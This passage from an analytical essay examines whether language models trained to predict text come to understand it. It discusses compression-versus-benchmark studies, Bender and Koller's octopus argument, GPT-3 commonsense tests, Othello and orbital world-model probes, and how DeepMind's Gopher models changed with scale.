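Even if a predictor good enough on every string must understand, that doesn't show that anyone can build one. Gwern recognized that the reasoning that made the pretraining thesis seem to him like a magic trick applies just as well to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which combines Solomonoff's predictor with planning and would be intelligent by almost any standard if it could run. He also mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's provably fast general problem-solvers, whose constant factors are so large that they would need computers larger than the universe. Prediction, too, might have led to understanding only at a scale no one could reach.

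The argument therefore establishes that a perfect predictor understands, but not that the next model will understand more. That would also require training to find the deep regularities before parameters, text or money run out. No theorem about compression shows that it will, and Gwern did not claim otherwise.

### The idea after GPT-3

Ilya Sutskever took up the compression argument in a 2023 lecture. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, credits him with the observation that the seemingly simple task of predicting the next word drives a network to compress its training data. This compression could be expected to produce general abilities because two bodies of text often share structure. For example, a program that compresses English and French encyclopedias separately has to store each shared fact twice, but one that compresses them together can store it once,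 along with rules for expressing it in each language. The number of bits saved measures how much one text reveals about the other, and a network that finds this saving has learned something from one text that it can use on the other.

Rae goes further and treats compression and intelligence as synonyms. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had earlier written that "understanding is compression". *Why We Care About Understanding* argues against equating them. Philosophers who study what understanding consists in rarely give compression a prominent place, which is weak evidence that the two differ, since philosophers may have missed the connection. A simpler objection is that a zip program shrinks a novel by spotting repeated strings, without understanding the plot. A defender can answer that a good reader could shorten the text much further, and that understanding begins only at high levels of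 compression. The defender must then say how high, and Falcon-7B makes that difficult. Some critics deny that a system trained on text alone can grasp meaning at all, however well it compresses. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, takes the view that compression captures aspects of intelligence "to some extent".

A sharper criticism is that networks exploit statistical regularities but do not find the programs that generate the data. The first million digits of π look random to a method that counts frequencies, but a short program prints them all, and Solomonoff's predictor would find that program. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this criticism of language models and argues that later training does not change the result. On its scale, which has "enumerated" at the low end, a 14-billion-parameter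 model scored 0.06 after pretraining, 0.07 after instruction training and 0.11 after training to reason. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model went from 0.14 to 0.20. These shifts are far smaller than the differences between families of models. The paper adds that both models were already so near the low end that their scores had little room to move, and that differences in how their files were converted could have hidden a real effect or created a false one. The results are at best suggestive evidence against the whole compression argument.

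### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on 31 public models and 12 benchmarks. They measured compression in bits per character on text newer than the models, with the same 1,900-token context for every model, and compared it with average scores in three areas. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rise in a perfectly straight line as bits fall. They found −0.93 overall, with a typical error of 3.1 points. The models with the highest and lowest losses in each area were:

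| Area and text | Highest loss: bits, average score | Lowest loss: bits, average score | Points gained per 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense (web pages) | Falcon-7B: 0.649, 47.9 | Llama-2-70B: 0.527, 63.1 | 1.2 |
| Coding (Python from GitHub) | Falcon-7B: 0.393, 8.5 | DeepSeek-Coder-33B: 0.225, 52.0 | 2.6 |
| Mathematics (research papers) | Falcon-7B: 0.541, 17.3 | Mixtral-8x7B: 0.394, 48.9 | 2.1 |

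Tiny differences in loss correspond to large differences in ability, as Gwern said they would, but the relationship depends heavily on the text used to measure loss. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. Low loss on general web text is therefore a poor guide to how well a model reasons about mathematics.

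The correlation is also neat partly because of what the researchers chose to include. Huang and colleagues left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because they scored above the line and seemed to have been trained on test problems. They asked the MMLU exam questions without showing the answer options, and the correlation was markedly weaker in the usual format. They also studied only well-trained models that had not been fine-tuned into assistants. Even so, individual models can fall far from the line. Jamba-52B and StarCoder2-15B compress Python almost equally well, at 0.244 and 0.238 bits, but average 35.1 and 47.6 on the coding tests.

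A bigger worry is that larger models with better data tend to do better at both compression and tests, so a correlation across models cannot separate the effect of lower loss from the effects of everything else that improves along with it. Huang and colleagues make a good case that compression is a measure of a model that is easy to run and hard to cheat, but a weaker case that compression makes the model capable.

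A straight line is also slightly at odds with the idea that the last bits are deepest, because each hundredth of a bit saved adds the same number of points. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a curve instead. The researchers tested code models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about programs in several languages. To stop badly formatted answers from hiding ability, they first trained each model briefly on about 5,000 examples in the right format. The logarithm of the average score rose in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.956. Each equal drop in loss therefore multiplies the score by the same factor, which adds more points to a strong model than to a weak one.

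That is closer to what Gwern's argument predicts, and Xuyang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers had seen only a nearly straight part of the curve. They report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the linear one, but these errors may not be comparable, because one fit predicts the score and the other its logarithm. The relationship was also weaker for any single kind of task than for the average, poor for the database language SQL, and nearly absent on one multi-language test, where some models filled their answers with repetition and noise. Any such curve also depends on the test's difficulty, because a score cannot keep growing by the same factor once it nears 100%.

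*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) uses "compression" differently, to mean discarding detail from a model's internal representations. In its account, models first expand these representations during training and then slowly compress them, and models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters struggle to do the compression. How close a model came to the best possible compression correlated with its performance on six benchmarks. This finding does not depend on how many bits the model needs to encode a text.

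The clearest case of prediction without comprehension comes from a small experiment with Tajik, a language that leading models handle poorly. *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (2026) describes further training of two Qwen models on Tajik text. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 1.83 after training on books alone, and its accuracy on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, rose 7.4 points over the original model's. The 0.6-billion-parameter model reached a similar loss, 1.95, but scored 30.9% on the test, where guessing gives 25%. On more than half of the questions, it chose the letter it picked most often. Its scores on English exam questions fell by 6 to 9 points.

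The evidence covers only one language and two model sizes, and the small model may have been too weak to handle the format of the questions. But the case matches one of the failures Gwern had imagined before GPT-3, in which a network keeps lowering its loss by learning the surface of the text. With more training text, the larger model's loss fell to 1.58 and its reading score rose further, to 9.9 points above the original, so for that model lower loss did go with better comprehension.

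## Whether a text predictor can learn what words mean

The argument from compression assumes that a good enough predictor can infer the facts behind a text. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) disagree, arguing that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, whatever its size or the amount of its training data. Their examples are BERT and GPT-2, but the argument applies to any model trained only to predict text, including GPT-3 and larger models.

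### Form, intent and the octopus

Bender and Koller separate form from meaning. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use expression e to convey intent i. An intent is what a speaker wants to achieve, such as getting someone to open a particular window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A second relation, C, links each expression to its conventional meaning, which stays constant across uses and must be testable against the world.

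A language model's training data contains many expressions but no intents. The model is like a student who has to learn a function from only a list of its inputs, and a longer list would not help. Bender and Koller cite Stevan Harnad's similar point that someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese.

In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

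Whether A notices that O has replaced B depends on what she wants to talk about. Small talk is easy to fake because a reply only has to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and could not build the catapult. But B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A accepts it because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O cannot connect her words with objects, so A would discover the deception if the bear did not kill her first.

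Bender and Koller also tried the bear question on GPT-2, which suggested punching the bear and running to the store, or strapping the sticks to one's chest. They gave it the prompt "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model. By the time the paper appeared in July 2020, GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers. This does not refute the argument about meaning, but it shows how hard it is to use that argument to predict what a text predictor will be unable to do.

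Bender and Koller also give two simpler thought experiments. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that both tests are ridiculous, because the training data lacks what the tests require.

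They also cite studies of how children learn language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings are good evidence that children need another person to learn a language, but weaker evidence about programs, which may learn differently.

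Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) repeated the conclusion in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mainly about the expense, environmental damage and social harms of ever larger models. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, on their account, it strings together forms from its training text according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. They add that it produces text without communicative intent or a model of the world, and that readers supply the coherence, as A does with O's replies. The claim that language models have no model of the world goes beyond the octopus argument, and researchers can test it.

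### Marcus and Davis test GPT-3

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, looked for evidence in GPT-3's answers. Their paper *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 tests from August 2020. OpenAI had refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts for them, nearly all at two settings, one that always picks the most probable next token and one with some randomness.

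Marcus and Davis (2020) described several of GPT-3's failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In one prompt, you accidentally pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. It looks fine, you can't smell it because you have a cold, and you are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story with you drinking it and dying. In another prompt, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 suggested removing the door, sawing it in half and taking away the top half. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model has "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world.

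Marcus and Davis designed the questions to be hard and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every question that the game answered sensibly and kept no record of those. They disclosed this and did not claim that the set was representative. The results therefore show that GPT-3 could fail badly on simple situations, but not how often it did.

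Some readers blamed the prompts. One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a person asked to continue a text ending in a question would not necessarily answer it, and others recommended framing the prompt as a question-and-answer session. The juice prompt has a similar problem. A poisoning scene might begin with someone sniffing a drink and smelling nothing, so death is a reasonable guess at the next line of a story, even though juice is unlikely to kill anyone. Marcus and Davis got the right answer by recasting the prompt as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, but objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a fair complaint about reliability, but by Gwern's rule about prompts, the right answer is still evidence of knowledge.

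The education writer Stephen Downes replied that the failures were mistakes of language that happened to be factual errors too, and he blamed the amount of training data. Later versions of GPT-3 did better on some published questions, but these improvements are hard to interpret. Once a failure is public, a later success on the same question may come from better general ability or from training on that question. In *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a blogger retested GPT-3 on a question about a supposed correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had earlier produced inventive nonsense, including a link between the prices of corn and krill, but now it answered every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The blogger also retried some of Marcus and Davis's prompts, and the post's title raises the suspicion that OpenAI had repaired the known failures.

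### Three replies to the octopus argument

Many philosophers and researchers think Bender and Koller underestimate what text contains. People write about what they did, saw and wanted, so text is indirect evidence about the world. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) hypothesizes that a body of text is a partial observation of hidden interactions between agents and their surroundings. Bender and Koller accept part of this, since they call messages a "projection" of the islanders' intents. But they think O cannot reconstruct those intents without some way to form and test hypotheses about them.

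Prediction may provide such a test, because a model that gives high probability to ice cream melting in a freezer will predict text less accurately. The test is weak because many different worlds could produce the same text, but it gets stronger as the text becomes more varied. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* predicts that models will be better at abstract, social and causal structure than at exact quantities or how things look and feel. On that view, O might know a good deal about how people behave when bears chase them but very little about how hard a stick is.

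A different reply places at least part of a word's meaning in its relations to other words. People understand "square root", for example, through its connections with multiplication, numbers and equations, not by having one pointed out to them. Harnad's dictionary is the natural objection, because a network of definitions linked only to each other seems to be about nothing. But a network may need only a few links to the world. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that found the geometry of colour space inside BERT, and another in which prompts taught language models to map words for colours and directions onto a simple represented world. If O's patterns have similar structure, showing it one coconut and one rope, with their names, might teach it far more than two words. Bender and Koller do not accept that this is enough. They take the slogan "meaning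 is use" to refer to use in the world by speakers with purposes, not to the distribution of words in a collection of text.

The last reply is that real training text contains more than form. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check other programs by stating, for example, that add(3, 5) should return 8. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could in principle get the meaning of Java from these, but say that human developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret unit tests. It is not clear why this would be necessary, since the expected result is one more token to predict, and a model that works out what the code does will predict it better. Ordinary text has equivalents, such as worked examples, instructions followed by reports of what happened, and dialogues that reveal a misunderstanding. The argument is valid for a learner that sees only form, but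 my main reservation is that GPT-3's training text may contain more than that.

### A board inside a predictor of Othello moves

Li and colleagues looked for a world model in a transformer trained on the board game Othello, where the state of the game is known exactly. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. They trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from the list of moves so far, using one token for each of the 60 squares that a player can fill. They did not give it the board or the rules. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs that earlier moves have flipped, and the list does not include those colours.

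After the model trained on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on test games was still 0.02%.

They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to tell from the model's internal vectors whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the model's best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on at least 25% of squares when trained on the vectors of an untrained network, so the trained model must have computed much of the information.

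A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing that information changed the model's predictions. They adjusted the vectors until the probe reported that a particular disc had the opposite colour, and repeated the adjustment in the later layers because the model tended to restore the original board. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 if they had not responded to the change. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Memorised sequences cannot explain this second result, since no game in the training data could have led to those boards.

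Simple linear probes had errors above 20% in this experiment, and Li and colleagues concluded that the encoding was nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a linear encoding in the same model. The model recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, whereas Li and colleagues had trained their probes to detect whether it was black or white. A linear probe may therefore fail only because researchers chose the wrong labels, even though the model encodes the information linearly.

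### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a different test, which examined what a trained predictor assumes when it learns something new from very little data. Their main example comes from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his law also applied to problems that Kepler's laws could not solve.

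Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it briefly on the gravitational force at 1% of the points in our own solar system and had it predict the rest. This should have been easy if the model had been using something like Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. In a larger test, they searched for the formula that best described its force predictions in five sets of simulated systems. They got a different nonsensical formula each time, and three of the five did not include distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law in all five sets.

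Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on Othello. When they trained one predictor to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong, yet the wrong board usually allowed the same legal moves as the right one. They concluded that such models recover "enough of" the board to predict the next move. This fits with Li and colleagues' results better than it first appears, since an error rate of 1.7% per square amounts to about one wrong square per board. Training on moves also helped with a new task. A transformer that had learned to predict moves could be trained to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

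They also gave three general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, with the forces labelled only as "outcomes". Most of the models' estimates of the remaining forces were poor, although their training text must have stated Newton's law many times. The experiment covered only five solar systems and one style of prompt, so it is only a hint that a model can learn the words of a law without applying it.

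Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than any other two. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, the model had only a blurred map of space, so it could not judge distance well enough to compute a force that depends on it. Making the token vectors longer hardly helped. In a simplified version of the problem, more data improved the map, but doubling the number of bins required more than twice the data to keep the map equally good.

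Liu and colleagues fed the coordinates in as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. The new models predicted better, but Newton's law still did not appear. Given 100 past positions, the models encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly. When the researchers cut the context to two positions, which is all that Newton's equations need, the models encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse roughly. The models with the longer context predicted better.

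This is awkward for the claim that lower loss leads to deeper understanding, because here the lower loss came with the shallower theory. Still, the elliptical shape of orbits is a real fact about them, not just a surface pattern. In Liu and colleagues' data, every planet moved alone around a sun of the same strength, so there were no cases where fitting ellipses would fail. Gwern argued that shallow solutions survive when the data is uniform. A fairer test of that argument would include comets passing close to large planets, or spacecraft firing their engines, where ellipses fail but Newton's law still holds.

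Research on stories bears more directly on the original dispute than research on planets. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) calls the evidence for world models inconsistent across domains. Models trained on Othello games have them, but transformers that predicted routes through a city almost perfectly had incoherent maps of it. In language, a 2023 study by Kim and Schuster tested whether models could track objects in boxes. Models trained on text alone failed completely, even at 175 billion parameters, and the first to succeed was GPT-3.5, which had also trained heavily on code. The 2026 paper reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can follow people and things through naturalistic stories better than human readers. The tests differ, but it now seems unlikely that the earlier failures came from a limit on what models can learn from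 text.

### What experiments can settle

Probes and interventions can determine whether a given model encodes a given fact about the situation behind its data, and whether its predictions use that encoding. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" claims that language models contain no model of the world. That claim is therefore empirical, and it is false as a general statement about sequence predictors. Tests such as those of Vafa and colleagues can also show how far an encoding carries over to new problems, and they have already shown that accurate prediction does not guarantee the right underlying model.

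Whether an encoded board amounts to meaning depends on how meaning is defined, so no probe can settle it. By Bender and Koller's definition it does not, since the Othello model has never dealt with discs or with players who have intentions. Someone who thinks meaning consists of relations between symbols could answer that the model has learned most of what there is to know about the token for a square. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a response to Bender and Koller's paper, describes the debate over form and meaning as one of "sometimes outright confusion", and much of the confusion comes from treating this choice of definition as an empirical finding.

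Bender and Koller's definition also has a drawback, which they acknowledge. Systems can learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, with no paired sentences. If such a system became as accurate as the best translators, they would have to say that accurate translation does not require understanding either language. That position is consistent, but it makes "understanding" a poor guide to what a system can do.

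Bender and Koller make one prediction about behaviour, which is that O's replies should eventually diverge from those of someone who knows what coconuts are, because people constantly have new things to say. The scaling hypothesis conflicts with this prediction but not with their definition of meaning. They allow that a model could learn meaning from text combined with photographs or records of successful communication, so a supporter of the scaling hypothesis could accept their whole argument and train models on video as well as text.

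## Gopher: which tasks gained from scale and which did not

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports how DeepMind trained one model design at six sizes and gave every model the same tests to measure what improved with scale. The largest is Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter model that Chinchilla later beat. Demis Hassabis, to whom Gwern had attributed the weak scaling hypothesis, co-wrote the paper.

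### Six models and 152 tasks

The models have 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. They are transformers much like GPT-2, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The text came from MassiveText, a 10.5-terabyte English collection that DeepMind built from web pages, books, news and code. DeepMind tuned the mixture to get good test results. Web pages that DeepMind selected itself made up 48% of the training text, books 27% and Wikipedia 2%.

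The 152 tasks include the 57 exam subjects of MMLU and 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collaborative set of tests for language models. For another 20, the researchers measured the loss on some body of text. The remaining 13 cover reading comprehension, fact-checking, factual questions and common sense.

Nearly all the tasks other than the loss measurements are multiple choice. As OpenAI had done with GPT-3, the researchers counted the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the model did not have to write anything. On a BIG-bench question about the missing end of a line from a Hindu chant, Gopher assigned a probability of about 45% to the correct ending and about 8% to the next most likely option. For MMLU and BIG-bench, the prompt also contained five solved questions.

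### Gopher against earlier systems

Gopher beat the best published results from earlier language models on 100 of the 124 tasks that had them. On the high-school questions in RACE, a set of English reading exams, it scored 71.6%. The previous best was 47.9%, from Megatron-Turing NLG, a model almost twice Gopher's size. On MMLU, Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023, so Gopher was ahead of their forecast.

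Gopher's lead over earlier models depended heavily on the subject. It averaged 73.4% on the 13 tasks that Rae and colleagues class as humanities, compared with 51.1% for the best earlier models. On the seven mathematics tasks, it averaged 36.7%, compared with 35.2%. Gopher did worse than GPT-3 on high-school mathematics (23.7% against 28.1%) and abstract algebra (25.0% against 30.0%), two tests on which guessing would score 25%.

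None of this shows how much size contributed, because Gopher was also trained on different text. GPT-3 is smaller, but it answered slightly more questions correctly on Natural Questions, a factual test (29.9% against 28.2%). Rae and colleagues suspected this was because Wikipedia made up a larger share of GPT-3's training text. They attributed some of Gopher's advantage in predicting books and articles to the larger share of books in its training text, 27% against 16% for GPT-3.

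### Gopher against smaller models trained on the same text

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers compared Gopher with the best of the five smaller models on each task. All six were trained on the same amount of text from the same sources. Gopher did no better on 16 tasks, up to 25% better on 57, and more than 25% better on 79.

These are relative gains, which can mislead. On a BIG-bench task called Implicit Relations, a rise from 27.3% to 36.4% counts as a 33% gain, although Gopher still got most questions wrong. On LAMBADA, the test of supplying a passage's last word, a rise from 68.5% to 74.5% counts as only 9%, although it removed a fifth of the remaining errors. Average accuracy gives a clearer picture. These averages come from the paper's task scores, grouped by its own categories:

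| Category (number of tasks) | 7.1 billion parameters | Gopher, 280 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities (13) | 29.9% | 73.4% |
| Social sciences (12) | 31.0% | 71.2% |
| Medicine (9) | 33.2% | 65.0% |
| Science and technology (15) | 30.5% | 52.5% |
| Reading comprehension (16) | 44.9% | 59.2% |
| Logical reasoning (18) | 38.4% | 49.0% |
| Mathematics (7) | 29.4% | 36.7% |

Rae and colleagues name reading comprehension among the areas that gained most from scale, but gains varied widely within the category. On the high-school RACE exams, accuracy rose from 30.6% for the 7.1-billion-parameter model to 71.6% for Gopher, slightly above the 69.4% that paid crowd workers achieved. The same category includes Hyperbaton, a test of whether adjectives are in their natural order, on which every model scored about 50%.

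In fact-checking, a model had to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim such as "Aristotle spent time in Athens", refutes it, or does not contain enough information to judge it. Without any evidence in the prompt, accuracy rose with model size and reached 50% for Gopher, where guessing would give 33%. Gopher could tell supported claims from refuted ones 78% of the time, but models stopped getting better at telling refuted claims from undecidable ones at about a billion parameters. With the relevant evidence in the prompt, going from 7.1 billion to 280 billion parameters helped only a little.

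The models judged whether comments from a public dataset were toxic after seeing up to 20 labelled examples. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The smaller models scored about 0.5 or worse, and Gopher reached 0.76. Size helped a lot, but classifiers trained specifically to detect toxicity do much better.

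Four BIG-bench tasks show the extremes, with the percentage of correct answers at each size:

| Task | 44 million | 117 million | 417 million | 1.4 billion | 7.1 billion | 280 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu Knowledge | 18.8 | 23.6 | 27.9 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 80.0 |
| Figure of Speech Detection | 5.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 52.7 |
| Mathematical Induction | 51.5 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 54.5 | 59.1 | 57.6 |
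| Temporal Sequences | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 25.4 | 19.0 |

Figure of Speech Detection had the largest relative gain, at 314%. The paper's main text gives the 7.1-billion-parameter model's score as 16.8%, but the 314% gain matches the 12.7% in its detailed results. Scores fell on Temporal Sequences, where the model must work out from a person's schedule when they could have done something. The small ups and downs in Mathematical Induction are within sampling error. Every score in that row is a multiple of 1/66, so the test probably had only 66 questions, which gives a score near 55% a standard error of about 6 points.

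The comparison has two weaknesses. DeepMind trained no models between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a 39-fold gap, so the results cannot show whether Gopher's gains came gradually or all at once. The two largest models also stored their parameters in a lower-precision format than the others. DeepMind later found that many of Gopher's parameters had gone many training steps without changing because the adjustments were too small for the format to record, so Gopher probably performed somewhat worse than a model of its size should have.

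### Memory and answer format

Exams in history, law and medicine mostly ask for facts, and a larger model can store more of them. TriviaQA supports this explanation well because the models had to write the answers themselves. With 64 examples in the prompt, the six models, from smallest to largest, answered 1.0%, 3.8%, 8.6%, 18.8%, 36.1% and 57.2% of the questions correctly. Science scores also fit this explanation. College biology rose from 27.1% at 7.1 billion parameters to 70.8% for Gopher, while high-school physics, which needs more calculation, rose from 27.8% to 33.8%. Rae and colleagues drew the same conclusion from fact-checking, where larger models seemed to know more facts without forming a deeper understanding of misinformation.

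Memory cannot explain all the gains, though. In RACE the passage is in the prompt, and identifying the figure of speech in a sentence depends more on interpretation than recall.

Some of the apparent gain from scale may come from the answer format. On MMLU and RACE, the model had to pick a letter from a list of options in the prompt. Rae and colleagues also tested RACE without listing the options, by scoring the full text of each answer, which raised the smaller models' scores and lowered Gopher's. The 7.1-billion-parameter model averaged 29.5% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, yet it answered more than a third of TriviaQA questions correctly in its own words. It probably knew more than it could show by picking letters. If so, scale helped Gopher use the format and also learn the subjects.

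### Multiplied errors

Mathematics and logic problems often take several steps, and one mistake ruins the answer. If a problem takes five steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 8% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 33%, and at 95% it solves 77%. If the 60% model guesses among four options whenever its working fails, it scores about 31%, which is hard to distinguish from the 25% expected from guessing alone. A larger model could therefore be much better at each step but score only slightly higher on the test.

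The Gopher results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Rae and colleagues found that size made little difference on BIG-bench tasks that require breaking a problem into steps, but there were only a few such tasks, and nobody measured accuracy on the individual steps. If the explanation is right, scores should rise sharply once each step becomes reliable, so the lack of improvement would be temporary.

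### Too little text for the largest model

Training every model on 300 billion tokens controls for the amount of data, but it favours the small models. The 7.1-billion-parameter model got 42 tokens per parameter and Gopher about one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts Gopher and GPT-3 far below the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. Rae and colleagues saw a symptom of this at the time. Loss followed a power law from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but on most collections of text Gopher's loss deviated clearly from that law. They wrote that either the model was undertrained or the law did not hold at that scale.

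Chinchilla partly tests whether Gopher was weak at reasoning because it was trained on too little text, since DeepMind used the same compute to train a smaller model on far more text. The average on the 18 logical reasoning tasks rose from 49.0% for Gopher to 59.8% for Chinchilla, about as much as it had risen between the Gopher models with 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. The score on one task, Logical Sequence, rose from 36.4% to 64.1%. The average rose less in the humanities, from 73.4% to 82.0%, though there was less room for improvement there. Undertraining therefore seems to account for a good part of Gopher's weakness in logic.

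The average over the seven mathematics tasks rose only from 36.7% to 38.4%. High-school mathematics improved from 23.7% to 31.9%, but college mathematics fell from 37.0% to 32.0%, and formal logic, which Rae and colleagues count as mathematics, fell from 35.7% to 33.3%. The small average gain is more striking because Chinchilla also had a slightly different vocabulary, which Hoffmann and colleagues said was particularly helpful for representing mathematics. Because of the changed vocabulary and the better optimizer, the logic gains may not all come from the extra text.

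The kind of training text matters too. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Galactica, a model designed for scientific knowledge, scored 41.3% on MMLU's mathematics questions, compared with 35.7% for Chinchilla. Galactica still answered most of them wrong, so better text did not solve the problem either.

### Answers without working

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. When Gopher chose among options, it had to read the problem, solve it and answer in a single pass through its 80 layers. This is a reasonable way to test recall, but it is less suited to multi-step calculation, which most people would struggle to do without writing anything down. Rae and colleagues chose it because, when models write freely, their scores also depend on the method used to pick each word.

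*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), published one month after the Gopher paper, describes prompts that contain solved problems with the intermediate steps written out. The model then writes its own steps before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text that the model reads next, so later steps can use earlier results. This method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT model and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gains were larger on more complicated problems.

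The model's parameters did not change, and a few worked examples are not enough to teach a model arithmetic. Much of the ability was therefore already there, but it would not have shown up on a test that required an immediate answer. This is the best evidence that Gopher's flat mathematics scores were partly a result of how the tests were scored.

The benefit also depended on size, appearing only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models did worse than with ordinary prompts because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. Errors still multiply when a model writes out its working, so a ten-step solution with 95% accuracy per step is right only about 60% of the time. Wei and colleagues examined mistakes made by a 62-billion-parameter PaLM and found that the 540-billion-parameter version corrected many of those in which the smaller model had skipped a step or misunderstood the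 question. Scale was thus improving mathematical reasoning in a way that Gopher's tests could not detect. However, these experiments did not retest Gopher, and GSM8K is a different test from MMLU, so the size of the effect on Gopher's scores is unknown.

Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to produce a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. By 2026 the leading systems can solve mathematics problems far harder than the high-school questions on which Gopher did no better than guessing. This does not settle whether they were wrong, because developers now add a lot after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the systems often write out long reasoning or run programs before they answer. Measuring how much of the improvement came from scale would require a series of purely pretrained models, each trained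 on enough text for its size and tested with and without written reasoning.

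## BIG-bench, sudden jumps and falling scores

Gopher's two biggest sizes were too far apart to show whether scores had climbed steadily or jumped between them, and BIG-bench allowed a closer look. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) presented this collection of more than 200 tests for language models, contributed by teams at Google, OpenAI and many other institutions. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), human experts checked how each task was built and supplied a baseline score.

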